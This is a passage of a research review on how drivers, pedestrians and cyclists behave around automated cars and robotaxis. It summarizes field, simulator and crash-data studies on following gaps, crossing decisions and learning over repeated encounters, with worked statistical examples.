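The drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of the car when it was disguised as automated, but the disguise made no significant difference to how closely they followed it. Half of them followed it more closely, and half kept farther back. Soni and colleagues attribute the contrast to who has to keep the distance. After pulling out or overtaking, drivers can leave the braking to the automated car behind them, but when they follow it, they have to brake themselves. The equipment may also be part of the reason, because the satellite positioning was accurate only to about 4 m, or more than a quarter of a second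 at the speeds driven. The test could easily have missed a small change in following distance.

Before the last three encounters with the disguised car, the researchers told about half of the participants in a note that it drove very safely and accurately predicted what others would do. This group's average critical gap shrank from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, and they left a shorter headway after overtaking. The others read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, which had no measurable effect. Participants said they could see a driver who would take over if something went wrong. An empty robotaxi has no such driver, so a warning might have more effect there.

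In a 2020 field test in China by Zhao and colleagues, summarized by Soni and colleagues, ten people drove behind an automated car. Those who believed in the technology followed it more closely than they followed a human driver, skeptics kept farther back, and people with neutral views drove the same way behind both. The groups were very small, with only ten drivers split among three attitudes. If the pattern is real, the average response in a city depends on how many drivers there trust the cars. A study could then find no average effect even if most drivers had changed their behavior, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

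### The conflict over following distance

Studies of recordings from public roads have produced conflicting results on whether people follow automated cars more closely. The largest set of recordings comes from 20 test cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran on a fixed route in Palo Alto, California. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023) prepared it for research in *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*. They also summarize a 2022 study of Waymo data by Wen, Cui and Jian, whose results conflict with those of Hu and colleagues. In *Sharing the Road*, Huang, Wen and colleagues studied only highways.

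| Study | Recordings | Cases behind an automated car | Compared with following a human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Cui and Jian | Waymo | 264 | Shorter headways, steadier speed |
| Hu and colleagues | Waymo, mostly city streets | 274 | No significant difference in headway, smaller gaps when stopped |
| Huang and colleagues | Waymo, highways | 229 | Shorter time gaps below 45 km/h, longer above 85 km/h |
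| Li and colleagues | Lyft, one route | 29,449 | Fitted time gap of 1.34 s instead of 1.51 s |

The Lyft figures come from a simple model in which the driver behind repeats the lead car's movements after a delay τ and at a fixed distance d. At a steady speed v, the spacing between the two cars is

s = v × τ + d.

A difference of 0.17 seconds in the fitted time gap, τ, corresponds to 2.4 m at 50 km/h, which is close to the difference in the cut-in study.

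Li and colleagues blame the conflict on small samples, and a rough calculation partly supports them. The curve that Hu and colleagues fitted for human drivers implies that headways have a standard deviation of about 1.6 seconds. With 274 cases behind automated cars and 1,032 behind human-driven ones, the standard error of the difference is

1.6 × √(1/274 + 1/1,032) ≈ 0.11 seconds.

If the true difference were 0.17 seconds, as in the Lyft data, a study of this size would find it statistically significant only about a third of the time, so the null result is weak evidence that there is no difference. But Wen, Cui and Jian found shorter headways with slightly fewer cases from the same company, so chance or the way each team selected its cases must also help explain the different results.

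Speed could produce opposite results even if everyone measured perfectly. In the highway data, the fitted time gaps in seconds, with the lead car's speed v in km/h, were roughly

- behind an automated car: 1.44 + 0.006 × v
- behind a human-driven car: 1.79 + 0.0005 × v.

At 30 km/h, drivers followed the automated car about 0.2 seconds more closely, and at 100 km/h they stayed about 0.2 seconds farther back. Huang and colleagues suggest that drivers may be curious about automated cars and feel more in control when tailgating at low speed. The effect reverses near 64 km/h, so a study that mixes slow and fast traffic might find no overall difference. Such a mix can't explain why Hu and colleagues found no difference in headway, because only 3.5 percent of their recordings came from freeways.

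The lead car's smoothness is another possible cause. In the Lyft data, people behind automated cars spent 55 percent of the time following at a steady speed, compared with 47 percent behind human drivers, and they spent less time accelerating. It is easier to stay close to a car that rarely changes speed, whoever is driving it. The steadier speeds that Wen, Cui and Jian found may have the same cause, since following a smoothly driven car makes a driver's own speed steadier. To isolate the response to automation, researchers would need to compare how people drive behind automated cars with how they drive behind equally smooth human drivers.

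Not all the evidence shows smoother driving behind automated cars. In *Characterizing Heterogeneous Car-Following Behaviors of Human Drivers in Mixed Traffic*, Sun, Huang and He (2024) sorted the drivers in the Lyft data into four styles, from cautious to aggressive. In all four, the shortest time to collision during an episode was lower behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones, meaning that drivers closed in faster for the distance they had. Behind automated cars, speeds were steadier in slow traffic but slightly less steady for the largest group of fast drivers. The researchers suspect that people find it harder to predict when an automated car will change speed. They also acknowledge that they didn't match the speeds of the lead cars, so drivers may have faced different situations behind the two kinds of car.

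Hu and colleagues also found that dangerously short times to collision were more common behind Waymo cars, and Huang and colleagues found shorter times when the lead car was travelling above 38 km/h. Wen, Cui and Jian found longer times. These results don't necessarily conflict with those on headway, because a driver can keep a generous distance and still react late.

In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He used a standard model of how drivers accelerate and brake, fitting it separately to each episode in Waymo's highway data. The fitted values differed significantly depending on whether the lead car was automated. This suggests that drivers respond to something about automated cars, but it doesn't show whether they recognize the cars as automated or only react to how they move.

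### Exploitation or recalibration

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo car's caution, or they may be recalibrating implicitly, coming to see the car as less risky and adjusting as they would to a human driver who brakes gently. They take the merging cars' higher speed as support for exploitation, but a driver who pulls away from the Waymo car hardly needs it to give way.

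Closer following is better explained by recalibration, because a driver stuck behind a car gets home no sooner by sitting 2 m nearer to it. Expecting gentler braking is a good reason to sit nearer. Suppose both cars are traveling at speed v, the driver behind needs a reaction time t, and the lead car and the car behind brake at rates a and b. To avoid a collision if both stop, the driver behind needs a gap of at least

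v × t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2a).

A driver following another car at 50 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and braking of 6 m/s², needs a gap of about 18 m if the car ahead might brake at 8 m/s². If he is sure that it won't brake harder than he can, he needs only about 14 m. If he leaves 14 m and the car ahead is an automated one that brakes at 8 m/s² for something he can't see, his gap is about 4 m too short.

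The evidence for exploitation comes mostly from situations where the driver has something to gain. In a 2019 German experiment by Trende and colleagues, summarized by Soni and colleagues, 17 people in a driving simulator had to cross or join traffic under time pressure. They were more likely to accept a gap in front of an automated car than in front of a human driver. The Dutch results are harder to interpret. Participants who reported more trust in the car accepted smaller gaps, which is consistent with recalibration. But on average, participants left the automated-looking car less room than the ordinary one even though they didn't trust it more, which looks more like relying on the other car to adjust.

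Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying what drivers stand to gain. Drivers who are exploiting the car should leave it less room when they are in a hurry and behave normally when they have nothing to gain. Drivers who have recalibrated should leave it less room in both situations.

### A difference between cars and a change over time

All of these road studies compare two kinds of car during the same period. To see what this leaves out, write A(t) for the typical gap that drivers leave in front of automated cars at time t, and H(t) for the gap they leave in front of human-driven ones. The studies estimate

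D(t) = H(t) − A(t)

at a single time. In the cut-in study D was 1.99 m, averaged over recordings from before 2021. That figure can't show whether drivers left automated cars less room from the first day or learned to do so.

If drivers learn from experience to take advantage of robotaxis, the difference between the gap they leave in front of other cars and the smaller gap they leave in front of robotaxis should grow over the years. But that difference can also stay the same while drivers become less careful around everyone. For example, if the gap shrinks from 7.5 m to 6.5 m in front of robotaxis and from 9.5 m to 8.5 m in front of other cars, the difference is still 2 m. To detect this change, researchers would also have to track the gap in front of other cars.

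The Dutch test offers slight evidence of learning. Participants who followed the disguised car before overtaking it left less headway when cutting back in over successive encounters. Those who overtook without slowing down showed no such trend. However, participants had read the note about the car before the last three encounters, so the effects of practice and information are difficult to separate. Each driver also took part in only one session, so the test can't show what a commuter does after two years of sharing the road with robotaxis.

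The lack of follow-up is more serious because the recordings are old. The Dutch test took place in July 2020, and Lyft's cars recorded their data between October 2019 and March 2020, so nearly all these measurements describe drivers with little or no experience of driverless cars. The ten drivers who started behind robotaxis in Phoenix in 2023 are an exception, but they are too few to establish a trend.

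### Rear-end crashes

If drivers follow robotaxis too closely, or cut in front of them and then brake, some should end up in rear-end crashes. Sun and colleagues cite earlier studies of crash reports, which found that rear-end crashes were the most common kind involving automated cars and that drivers were more likely to run into the back of an automated car than of a human-driven one. The first finding is weak evidence of adaptation, because rear-end crashes also become a larger share of the total when automated cars avoid other kinds of crashes. For example, if human drivers have four crashes per million miles and are hit from behind in one of them, an automated car that avoids two of the other three has two crashes per million miles, including one hit from behind. The share of such crashes rises from 25 to 50 percent, although other drivers hit the automated car from behind just as often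 as they hit human-driven cars.

The second finding is more relevant, but only with a fair human baseline. Researchers need to compare how often per mile other drivers hit automated and human-driven cars from behind, on the same streets and at similar hours, because stop-and-go city traffic produces more of these crashes than an open freeway. They also need to compare crashes of the same severity. Operators report minor bumps that two human drivers might settle between themselves, so comparing operator reports with police records would make robotaxis look worse than they are. Kusano and colleagues make the right kind of comparison, between crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars and human benchmarks. To detect adaptation, they would have to separate the crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo car from behind, and track them by city and year.

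Even a fair baseline would not isolate the behavior of the drivers behind. The rate at which they hit a car can be written as

R = B × q,

where B is how often the car brakes hard per mile and q is the probability that the driver behind fails to stop in time. If an automated car brakes hard twice as often as a human driver, R doubles without any change in how closely people follow it. Conversely, if it brakes hard half as often, and people follow so closely that q rises by 50 percent, R falls by a quarter. The crash figures would then look like an improvement even though the drivers behind had become less careful.

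Most rear-end crashes in city traffic are too slow to injure anyone seriously, so Waymo's claim of 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes doesn't show whether drivers have adapted to robotaxis. To find out, researchers would need to know how hard each robotaxi was braking and how far back the other car was in the seconds before impact. The robotaxi's sensors record both, so operators could answer the question by publishing these figures for every rear-end crash and for hard stops that did not end in one.

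## What pedestrians and cyclists do around driverless cars

Pedestrians and cyclists have a strong reason to be careful around robotaxis, because misjudging one could injure them, whereas a driver usually risks only minor damage to the car. In most field studies, pedestrians and cyclists are careful. But those studies mostly used test cars, slow shuttles and cars with a hidden driver, rather than the robotaxis that now operate daily in some cities.

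### How a pedestrian decides to cross

A pedestrian at the curb first has to judge how soon the next car will arrive. Around human drivers, people rarely accept a gap shorter than two seconds and more often want at least three, according to research that Hulse (2022) reviews in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*. Some researchers think that people judge the distance more than the time. If so, they leave themselves less time to cross in front of faster cars, because a 30 m gap lasts 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h but only 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h.

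The eye can also pick up the time directly. A car of width w at distance d fills an angle θ of roughly w/d in the pedestrian's view. If the car approaches at speed v, that angle grows at a relative rate of

(change in θ per second) / θ = v/d,

which is one divided by the time until the car arrives. The image of a car three seconds away is therefore growing at a rate of a third per second. This growth is called looming.

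Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, studied 137 people who crossed in front of sensor-equipped cars in Boston and Singapore. People were more likely to speed up when the car loomed quickly, perhaps to get out of its way, but more likely to slow down when its speed relative to theirs was high. The model predicted their choices correctly only 58 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. It also counted anyone whose pace fell by more than 1 percent as slowing down and everyone else, including people walking steadily, as speeding up. The study had no comparison with ordinary cars, so it can't show whether automation changed how anyone crossed.

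Pedestrians also look for signs of what the driver intends. Early braking suggests that the driver will yield, and eye contact can confirm it. Explicit signals are uncommon. Hulse cites studies in which only 3 to 4 percent of pedestrians gestured or spoke to drivers, although people gestured in 17 percent of encounters in a station car park in Leeds.

A driverless car has no driver to make eye contact or gesture, but some people act as if one were there. Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023) report in *I, AV* that when they drove a car with a concealed driver around the University of Nottingham campus, some pedestrians gestured to it or seemed to thank it. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people who regularly encountered driverless cars in American cities. Some of them described eye contact as a cue even when nobody was in the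 driver's seat.

Pedestrians and cyclists can still see an automated car's distance, speed and braking, but the car may brake in an unfamiliar way. In *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, Elayan and Kontar (2025) analyzed overhead video of automated and human-driven cars turning left at junctions in Washington, D.C. In several cases, a pedestrian began to slow as an automated car entered the junction and kept slowing although the car did nothing sudden. Elayan and Kontar suspect that the car's smooth approach gave no visible sign that it would yield. They write that human drivers often slowed earlier and so gave a clearer signal, but elsewhere they report that the automated cars generally began slowing first.

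### The ghost driver

In *Ghost Driver*, the first field study of pedestrians around an apparently driverless car, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a man dressed as a car seat in the front of a Volkswagen. The car had a lidar on its roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". They filmed 67 encounters on the Stanford campus in 2015, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. Of the 30 people they interviewed afterward, 26 believed the car was driving itself.

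Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided passing in front of the car, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from under 1 percent to about 10 percent. Both avoided it on the second day, when the driver had instructions to approach faster and to start moving again after a full stop. Others hesitated when the car restarted, but most still crossed. The researchers had expected the missing eye contact to cause confusion, because drivers in an earlier experiment had stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them.

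The study provides little evidence on whether pedestrians exploit driverless cars. The pedestrians at the crosswalk had the right of way, so crossing first was normal. The researchers judged by eye that people crossed normally, without filming an ordinary car for comparison.

Later studies that did make the comparison had conflicting results. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) cites one hidden-driver study in which pedestrians felt less comfortable in front of the automated-looking car and another in which they crossed the same way in front of both. It notes that such studies use low speeds for safety, which limits what they can test. Because the hidden driver also drives like a human, participants never encounter the behavior of a real automated car, as Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out in *Towards Human-Centric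 Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*.

### Crossing sooner

Questionnaires provide the clearest support for the idea that people will cross sooner in front of automated cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes an Australian survey of 493 people, in which respondents were significantly more willing to cross in risky situations if the approaching car was automated. Camara and Fox cite a 2017 questionnaire by Deb and colleagues as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of cars that always stop. These answers show what people imagine they would do, and they vary between surveys. The 267 people in Hulse's British survey, for example, didn't think pedestrians were less vulnerable around automated vehicles.

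People were less bold in virtual reality. In a Dutch experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, which Hulse summarizes, the size of the gap, the speed of the car and the type of crossing predicted whether people crossed, but whether the car was automated did not. In a French experiment by Dommes and colleagues, also summarized in *Wait or cross?*, 60 participants set off later and took longer to cross in front of automated cars.

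The French participants made one exception, accepting shorter gaps when an automated car in the near lane had given way and a human driver was approaching in the far lane. In theory, the human driver should have deterred them, but they may have treated the first car's stop as a signal that the whole road was safe. Nobody could get hurt in the simulation, but if people do the same on real streets, a robotaxi that yields correctly could still lead someone into the path of another car.

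Hulse observed 330 encounters with automated shuttle pods in London. Pedestrians who began crossing boldly became less bold, and she concluded that they were uncertain and uncomfortable, not taking undue risks. The pods ran in a shared space, a street layout that reduces the separation between vehicles and pedestrians. Such layouts change behavior even without automation. Pedestrians on a street in New Zealand gave way in 91 percent of encounters before it became a shared space, and went first in 52 percent afterward. Anyone who compared pods in a shared space with cars on an ordinary street could easily mistake the effect of the layout for an effect of automation.

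None of these studies measures how often people cross sooner in front of robotaxis. The experiments suggest that the average effect is small or reversed, but they tested people with little or no experience of cars that reliably stop.

### Crossing where it is not allowed

Evidence that people cross illegally because a car is driverless is mostly anecdotal. Nordhoff and colleagues heard of people recklessly crossing in front of driverless cars, but those crossings may have been legal. Crossing away from a marked crosswalk is also common around human drivers. In research Hulse reviews, 60 to 65 percent of pedestrians at unmarked crossing points did not wait for approaching vehicles to pass.

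In a Canadian virtual-reality experiment by Farooq and colleagues, participants preferred dealing with automated cars to ordinary ones, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the car from that of the crossing rules. Participants could jaywalk in front of ordinary cars but did not have priority, whereas the researchers told them that they had priority over automated cars. Hulse points out that their preference may reflect the danger of crossing without priority. The results do not show how often people cross illegally in front of robotaxis.

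### Testing the car

Some people step out to see whether the car will stop. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler did this at a crosswalk and, within a week, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that drove past without yielding, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. His count doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that Waymo's cars did not always yield to someone in a crosswalk.

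Waymo told Fowler that its software predicts whether a pedestrian is going to cross. If it does, a person who steps out and waits may seem to be letting the car go first, while striding out without looking is more likely to make it stop. Pedestrians who learned this would become bolder because caution didn't work, even though the car yields less readily than the theory of exploitation assumes.

People rarely seem to test driverless cars on purpose. Rothenbücher and colleagues describe people photographing the car and searching for its driver, but nobody stepping out to test its brakes. In Soni and Fox's experiment, people admitted to testing the car in only three of 540 crossings. Small studies like these could easily miss rare behavior that a large fleet would still encounter every day. If people tested robotaxis on one ride in a thousand, California's 357,000 weekly rides would produce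 about 50 tests a day. People who block a car to harass its passengers have a different aim, although their behavior may look like testing for the first few seconds.

### Waiting longer

Waiting has the best support of the four behaviors. In interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, residents most commonly reported being more cautious around driverless cars, letting them pass, and waving or gawking at them. The researchers recruited people who regularly encountered these cars, so their caution was not just a reaction to a first encounter. But the researchers couldn't tell from interviews how many times someone waited, and nine of the 52 participants came from a Reddit forum about self-driving cars or through its members.

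The Washington recordings offer the closest thing to a direct comparison of how people cross in front of automated and human-driven cars. Elayan and Kontar searched for pedestrians who were walking, slowed down and then sped up again while a car turned left within 15 m of them. They found nine cases involving automated cars and 14 involving human-driven ones. The recordings contain only 28 automated-car tracks. Half cover all four left turns on the route and the rest cover only some, so the automated cars made at most 98 recorded left turns, with at least one hesitation for every 11 turns. We can't tell whether that rate is high without knowing how many left turns human drivers made near pedestrians. The automated cars' route, four left turns in succession, also looks more like a test circuit than a robotaxi service.

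Pedestrians also often hesitate around human drivers. Hulse cites an observational study in China in which 41 percent of pedestrians stepped off the curb and then stopped, and 11 percent stepped back. A few people hesitating in front of a driverless car is therefore weak evidence of distrust.

People may also wait because they can't tell what a stopped car is doing. A human driver who stops beside someone at the curb usually means "go ahead", but an automated car may stop because its software can't determine what to do. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen called this the halting problem in a 2023 study of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos (described in University of Copenhagen, 2023). *Self driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* (Inside Autonomous Vehicles) recounts one video in which two parents waved a self-driving car on. The car instead stopped next to the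 family for 11 seconds, then moved off just as they began to cross, and they jumped back onto the sidewalk.

Videos like this show in detail how an encounter goes wrong, but not how often. People upload clips because something interesting happens in them, so thousands of uneventful crossings never reach YouTube.

Pedestrians' caution also depends on how the car drives. In a virtual-reality experiment in *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), colored lights on the cars indicated their driving style. Participants stepped out quickly when every car's light meant it would negotiate, and waited longer when some cars' lights marked them as aggressive. If real pedestrians respond in the same way, they will wait longer when an operator makes its cars more assertive, whatever they think of automation in general.

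### Cyclists

Cyclists spend much longer near a robotaxi than pedestrians crossing the road do. They may ride beside it for several blocks, and have to decide how much room to leave and whether to claim the lane by riding in the middle so that nobody can squeeze past. A car that reliably keeps its distance makes claiming the lane both less necessary and less risky, so theory alone doesn't predict whether cyclists will do it more or less often.

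The best-known observations come from CityMobil2, a European project that tested small automated shuttles. Madigan and colleagues (2019) analyzed 22 hours of video from La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece. Pedestrians and cyclists kept as far from the shuttles as they could when there was room. Cyclists in particular rode close alongside on narrow stretches instead of waiting for the shuttle to pass. Camara and Fox cite this study as evidence that people may take advantage of automated vehicles, but a cyclist on a narrow road may ride close to any slow vehicle.

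Hulse's analysis of people passing the pods in London included cyclists and joggers, and found a high rate of yielding. None of the people who clearly avoided the Stanford car was a cyclist, but only 18 of the encounters took place at the traffic circle. These results, from a campus and from slow shuttles, don't show whether cyclists claim the lane more often in front of robotaxis.

Being close to a driverless car is dangerous when it behaves unexpectedly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes three events, some real and some simulated, in which a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo car at low speed. In each, the car had just stopped in a way the person may not have expected. A cyclist who trusts a robotaxi enough to follow it closely is relying on it not to brake without a visible reason.

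Cyclists' attitudes toward automated cars are better documented than how they ride around them. Pittsburgh's transportation department surveyed more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists between March and June 2021, when companies were testing automated cars in the city. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalyzed the answers and found that in every age group, people with cycling experience rated the cars as safer than others did. Among car owners, the average safety rating rose from 2.8 out of 5 for those not at all familiar with the technology to 4.0 for those extremely familiar with it. Familiarity may have made people more positive, or enthusiasts may have learned more about the technology.

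### Chinese cities

There is even less evidence about how pedestrians behave around the large robotaxi fleets in China. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports interviews with Chinese passengers, who described the cars as overcautious. One said that a robotaxi "keeps letting others go", and another said that drivers dared to cut in front of it. A passenger who had ridden in Wuhan said that drivers there won't necessarily yield.

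These accounts support the idea that some drivers exploit robotaxis in China, but they come from passengers who were annoyed by delays and may not have noticed the people who waited. They include almost nothing about what pedestrians do. American results may not apply in China, because pedestrians who are used to drivers not yielding may be slower to trust a car that does, or may gain more from its yielding once they do.

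### Predicted exploitation and observed caution

Researchers have mostly seen people cross normally around driverless cars, hesitate or let the car go first, though there are scattered reports of people taking advantage of the cars. Millard-Ball had predicted that people would cross with impunity once they could count on cars to stop. The findings count against the idea that seeing an empty driver's seat is enough to make most pedestrians bold.

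It is much weaker evidence against the prediction itself, which concerns people who are almost certain that the car will yield. The people on the Stanford campus could not know how the car would behave, and Fowler's experience gave him good reason to doubt that a Waymo would stop. Pedestrians who already had priority at a crosswalk, or who met a slow pod, had little to gain by forcing the vehicle to yield.

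To measure exploitation, researchers would have to film the same crossings over the same hours and record every gap that pedestrians accepted or refused, in front of both robotaxis and human-driven cars. They would need far more data than these studies collected. Suppose 20 percent of people accept a four-second gap in front of a human driver and 25 percent do so in front of a robotaxi. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, a study needs about

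7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,100

four-second gaps in front of each kind of car. A robotaxi's sensors record the pedestrians around it on every trip, so a large operator could probably collect its half of the sample quickly. The other half would need cameras at the same crossings, or robotaxi recordings that also show how people cross in front of nearby human drivers.

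## How reactions change as robotaxis become familiar

Most people in the studies described so far had rarely or never encountered an automated car. Someone who lives where robotaxis operate may encounter several a day, and at least four processes can then change their reactions.

A novelty effect is a reaction that people have because something is new, and it fades as the thing becomes familiar. Around robotaxis, people film the car, wave at it or keep well back. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) reports that participants waited longer to cross among automated vehicles, and attributes this to unfamiliarity. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the extra caution should fade as people get used to the cars, even if they learn nothing about how the cars drive.

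Habituation is the weakening of a response to something encountered repeatedly without consequence. A resident who looked up at every robotaxi in the first month may not notice them by the sixth, but that resident doesn't necessarily expect the cars to stop. Learning to expect them to yield depends on how the cars behave.

Irritation builds up when small delays keep happening. Chinese passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* complained that robotaxis tend to respond only after the car ahead has fully started moving. The same interviews suggest that trust grew with repeated good rides, so people can come to trust a robotaxi and still find it annoying.

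| Process | First week | First year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty effect | Staring, filming, extra caution or deliberate testing | Mostly fades | Returns mainly with visitors or a new type of car |
| Habituation | Little change | People pay the cars less attention | Attention stays low until something surprising happens |
| Learning that the car yields | Little change, because most people have few encounters | Frequent pedestrians cross sooner | Confidence levels off, and drops after a failure |
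| Irritation | Low | Grows with each delay | Persists unless the cars drive differently |

Fading caution, learned confidence and impatience would all make people go sooner, so a drop in waiting times doesn't show which process caused it.

### A worked example of learning

Suppose a pedestrian remembers ten encounters at crosswalks, in which seven cars yielded and three did not. The pedestrian therefore expects the next car to yield with a probability of 70 percent. Robotaxis then arrive, and each one yields. After n of these encounters, the expectation is

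(7 + n) / (10 + n).

The pedestrian's expectation that the next robotaxi will yield rises to 85 percent after 10 yields, 92.5 percent after 30 and exactly 95 percent after 50. The 51st yield takes it past 95 percent, the threshold for crossing to be worthwhile in the crosswalk game. After 60 yields, the expectation is 67/70, or 95.7 percent. If the next robotaxi fails to yield, it falls to 67/71, or 94.4 percent, and the pedestrian needs to see ten more yields before it is above the threshold again.

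The numbers are illustrative, but they show why pedestrians become confident around a reliable car. If a robotaxi fails to yield once in a thousand encounters, about 95 percent of pedestrians will see 51 yields in a row and pass the threshold without ever seeing a failure. Pedestrians who meet only human drivers who yield 70 percent of the time will still expect a yield about 70 percent of the time, however many encounters they have.

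A failure to yield is also more dangerous once people are confident. A pedestrian who sees a 70 percent chance that the car will yield is still waiting on the curb when it drives through, but at 95.7 percent the pedestrian may already be in the road. Yet a failure after 60 yields lowers that estimate by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 6.4 at the start, because there are more good encounters to set against it.

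The model can't fully explain why pedestrians step out in front of robotaxis. If being hit is a million times as bad as the time saved is good, this pedestrian would need about three million yields before stepping out. People who do step out must be relying on something else, such as seeing the car brake or hearing from others that it always stops. They may also decide that the three bad encounters with human drivers are irrelevant to robotaxis.

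### Experiments with repeated encounters

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds tested what happens when a reliable signal fails. They had 60 people face an automated car 50 times in a room-sized simulator. A band of light on the car pulsed to signal that the car would yield, and the participants knew what the light meant. During the first 36 trials, the light came on 18 times and the car yielded each time. People gradually entered the road a little sooner and felt slightly less at risk.

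In trial 37 the light came on, but the car kept going at 48 km/h, and 35 percent of participants walked onto the road. That figure leaves out seven participants who had often walked in front of cars that weren't yielding. Average trust fell to about 2 on a ten-point scale, then recovered as soon as the light worked again.

The light failed a second time on trial 50. One group was used to seeing the light before the car braked, and nobody in it stepped out. Some people did in the other group, which was used to seeing the light a second after braking began. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that people in the first group had learned from the earlier failure to check that the car was slowing. The effect lasted at least 13 trials, but the whole experiment took about an hour.

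*Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, *Human Factors*, 2024) showed that people also bring expectations from ordinary traffic. Thirty people in virtual-reality headsets each faced an approaching car 90 times. In one block of 30 trials the car gave no signal, in another it showed an unfamiliar pulsing light, and in the third it flashed its headlights, as British drivers commonly do to let someone go first. The car stopped for the pedestrian in 24 trials of each block. In the other six it gave the same signal but was slowing for a traffic light farther on.

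Eleven of the 14 collisions happened with the flashing headlights, or about one in every 16 trials in which the headlights were misleading. Nine of those 11 came the first or second time in a block that the car didn't stop for the pedestrian. Over the trials in which it did stop, participants waited longer before crossing in front of flashing headlights, but seem to have crossed sooner when there was no signal. That looks like learning, because habituation alone would not make people more careful around a signal that had misled them. Each person attended one session, so Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the caution lasted until the next day.

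New signals take longer than familiar ones to affect when people cross. *Learning to interpret novel eHMI* describes an experiment in which people crossed about one second sooner when the headlights flashed. An unfamiliar light had no effect until they had completed at least 12 trials, and then they crossed only about 0.2 seconds sooner. Instruction can replace some of this practice. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) describes a virtual-reality study of 30 people, half of whom watched a short explanatory video. Their trust and sense of safety improved immediately, while the others needed repeated encounters. News reports and video clips might also speed up learning in a city, whether or not they are accurate.

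Few experiments last longer than a day. In *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024) had 24 people in Germany make four virtual crossings on each of three days within a week. Between the first and third days, perceived safety rose from 1.77 to 2.38 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the average crossing time, including the wait, fell from 20.2 to 18.7 seconds. But participants spent longer in the first lane (3.2 seconds, up from 2.7), perhaps because they no longer hurried. The changes carried over from one day to the next, but the study doesn't show whether they lasted beyond that week.

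An earlier virtual-reality study of 18 people, *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions* (Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio, 2022), also found that trust rose and crossing times fell with repetition. The researchers call this habituation, but learning seems a better name because growing trust is a change in what people expect. People may also have crossed faster because they were getting used to the headset.

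Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, studied this question on a public road in China where commercial robotaxis operate. For 20 minutes, 33 people walked back and forth over a crosswalk without a traffic light, as often as they felt was safe. A car operated by Pony AI drove past repeatedly. Participants had heard that the car was fully unmanned, but it had a safety driver, who never intervened.

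Trust in automated cars was higher after the test than before. The rise was larger among people who said afterward that they felt safe crossing in front of such cars, and the final statistical model shows no significant rise apart from that link (p = 0.2). People who admitted to careless habits, such as crossing without looking, trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest that careless pedestrians came to trust the cars because the cars always responded safely, while polite pedestrians waited and learned less. This is plausible, but in their model carelessness is associated with higher trust both before and after the test, not with a larger increase, so careless people may have trusted the cars from the start. The paper reports only what people felt, not whether they crossed sooner by the end.

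Studies of drivers rarely include enough encounters to show learning. In one of the most thorough tests of an automated car designed to negotiate with human drivers, described by Scarì and colleagues, each of the 24 participants met the car only three times. Drivers also don't all adapt in the same direction. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* (Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, 2022) reports a simulator study in which 18 people drove among either automated or ordinary cars. Among automated cars, their average time gap to the car ahead shrank from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds when they joined a highway from a ramp, but grew from 3.0 to 3.5 seconds when they started on the highway. In both situations, some drivers' gaps shrank and others' grew.

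Drivers may also copy the traffic around them. In a 2014 simulator study by Gouy and colleagues, summarized by Aramrattana and colleagues, people followed the car ahead more closely when automated vehicles in the next lane drove 0.3 seconds apart rather than 1.4 seconds. If this happens on real roads, robotaxis that keep long gaps could make nearby drivers more careful, even as those drivers learn that they can cut in front of the robotaxis.

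### Opinion in cities with robotaxis

Public opinion in San Francisco has become much more favorable. In a July 2025 poll of 802 voters commissioned by the advocacy group GrowSF (*Autonomous Vehicle Support*, 2025), two-thirds supported autonomous vehicles, up from less than half in 2023, and strong opposition had fallen from 35 to 16 percent. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes the shift to people getting used to the cars and to the cars' safety record.

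A later San Francisco Chronicle poll also found largely positive views of Waymo cars (Mass Transit, *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*). According to the article, tourists once took selfies with the cars and critics put traffic cones on their hoods, which fits the idea that strong early reactions fade.

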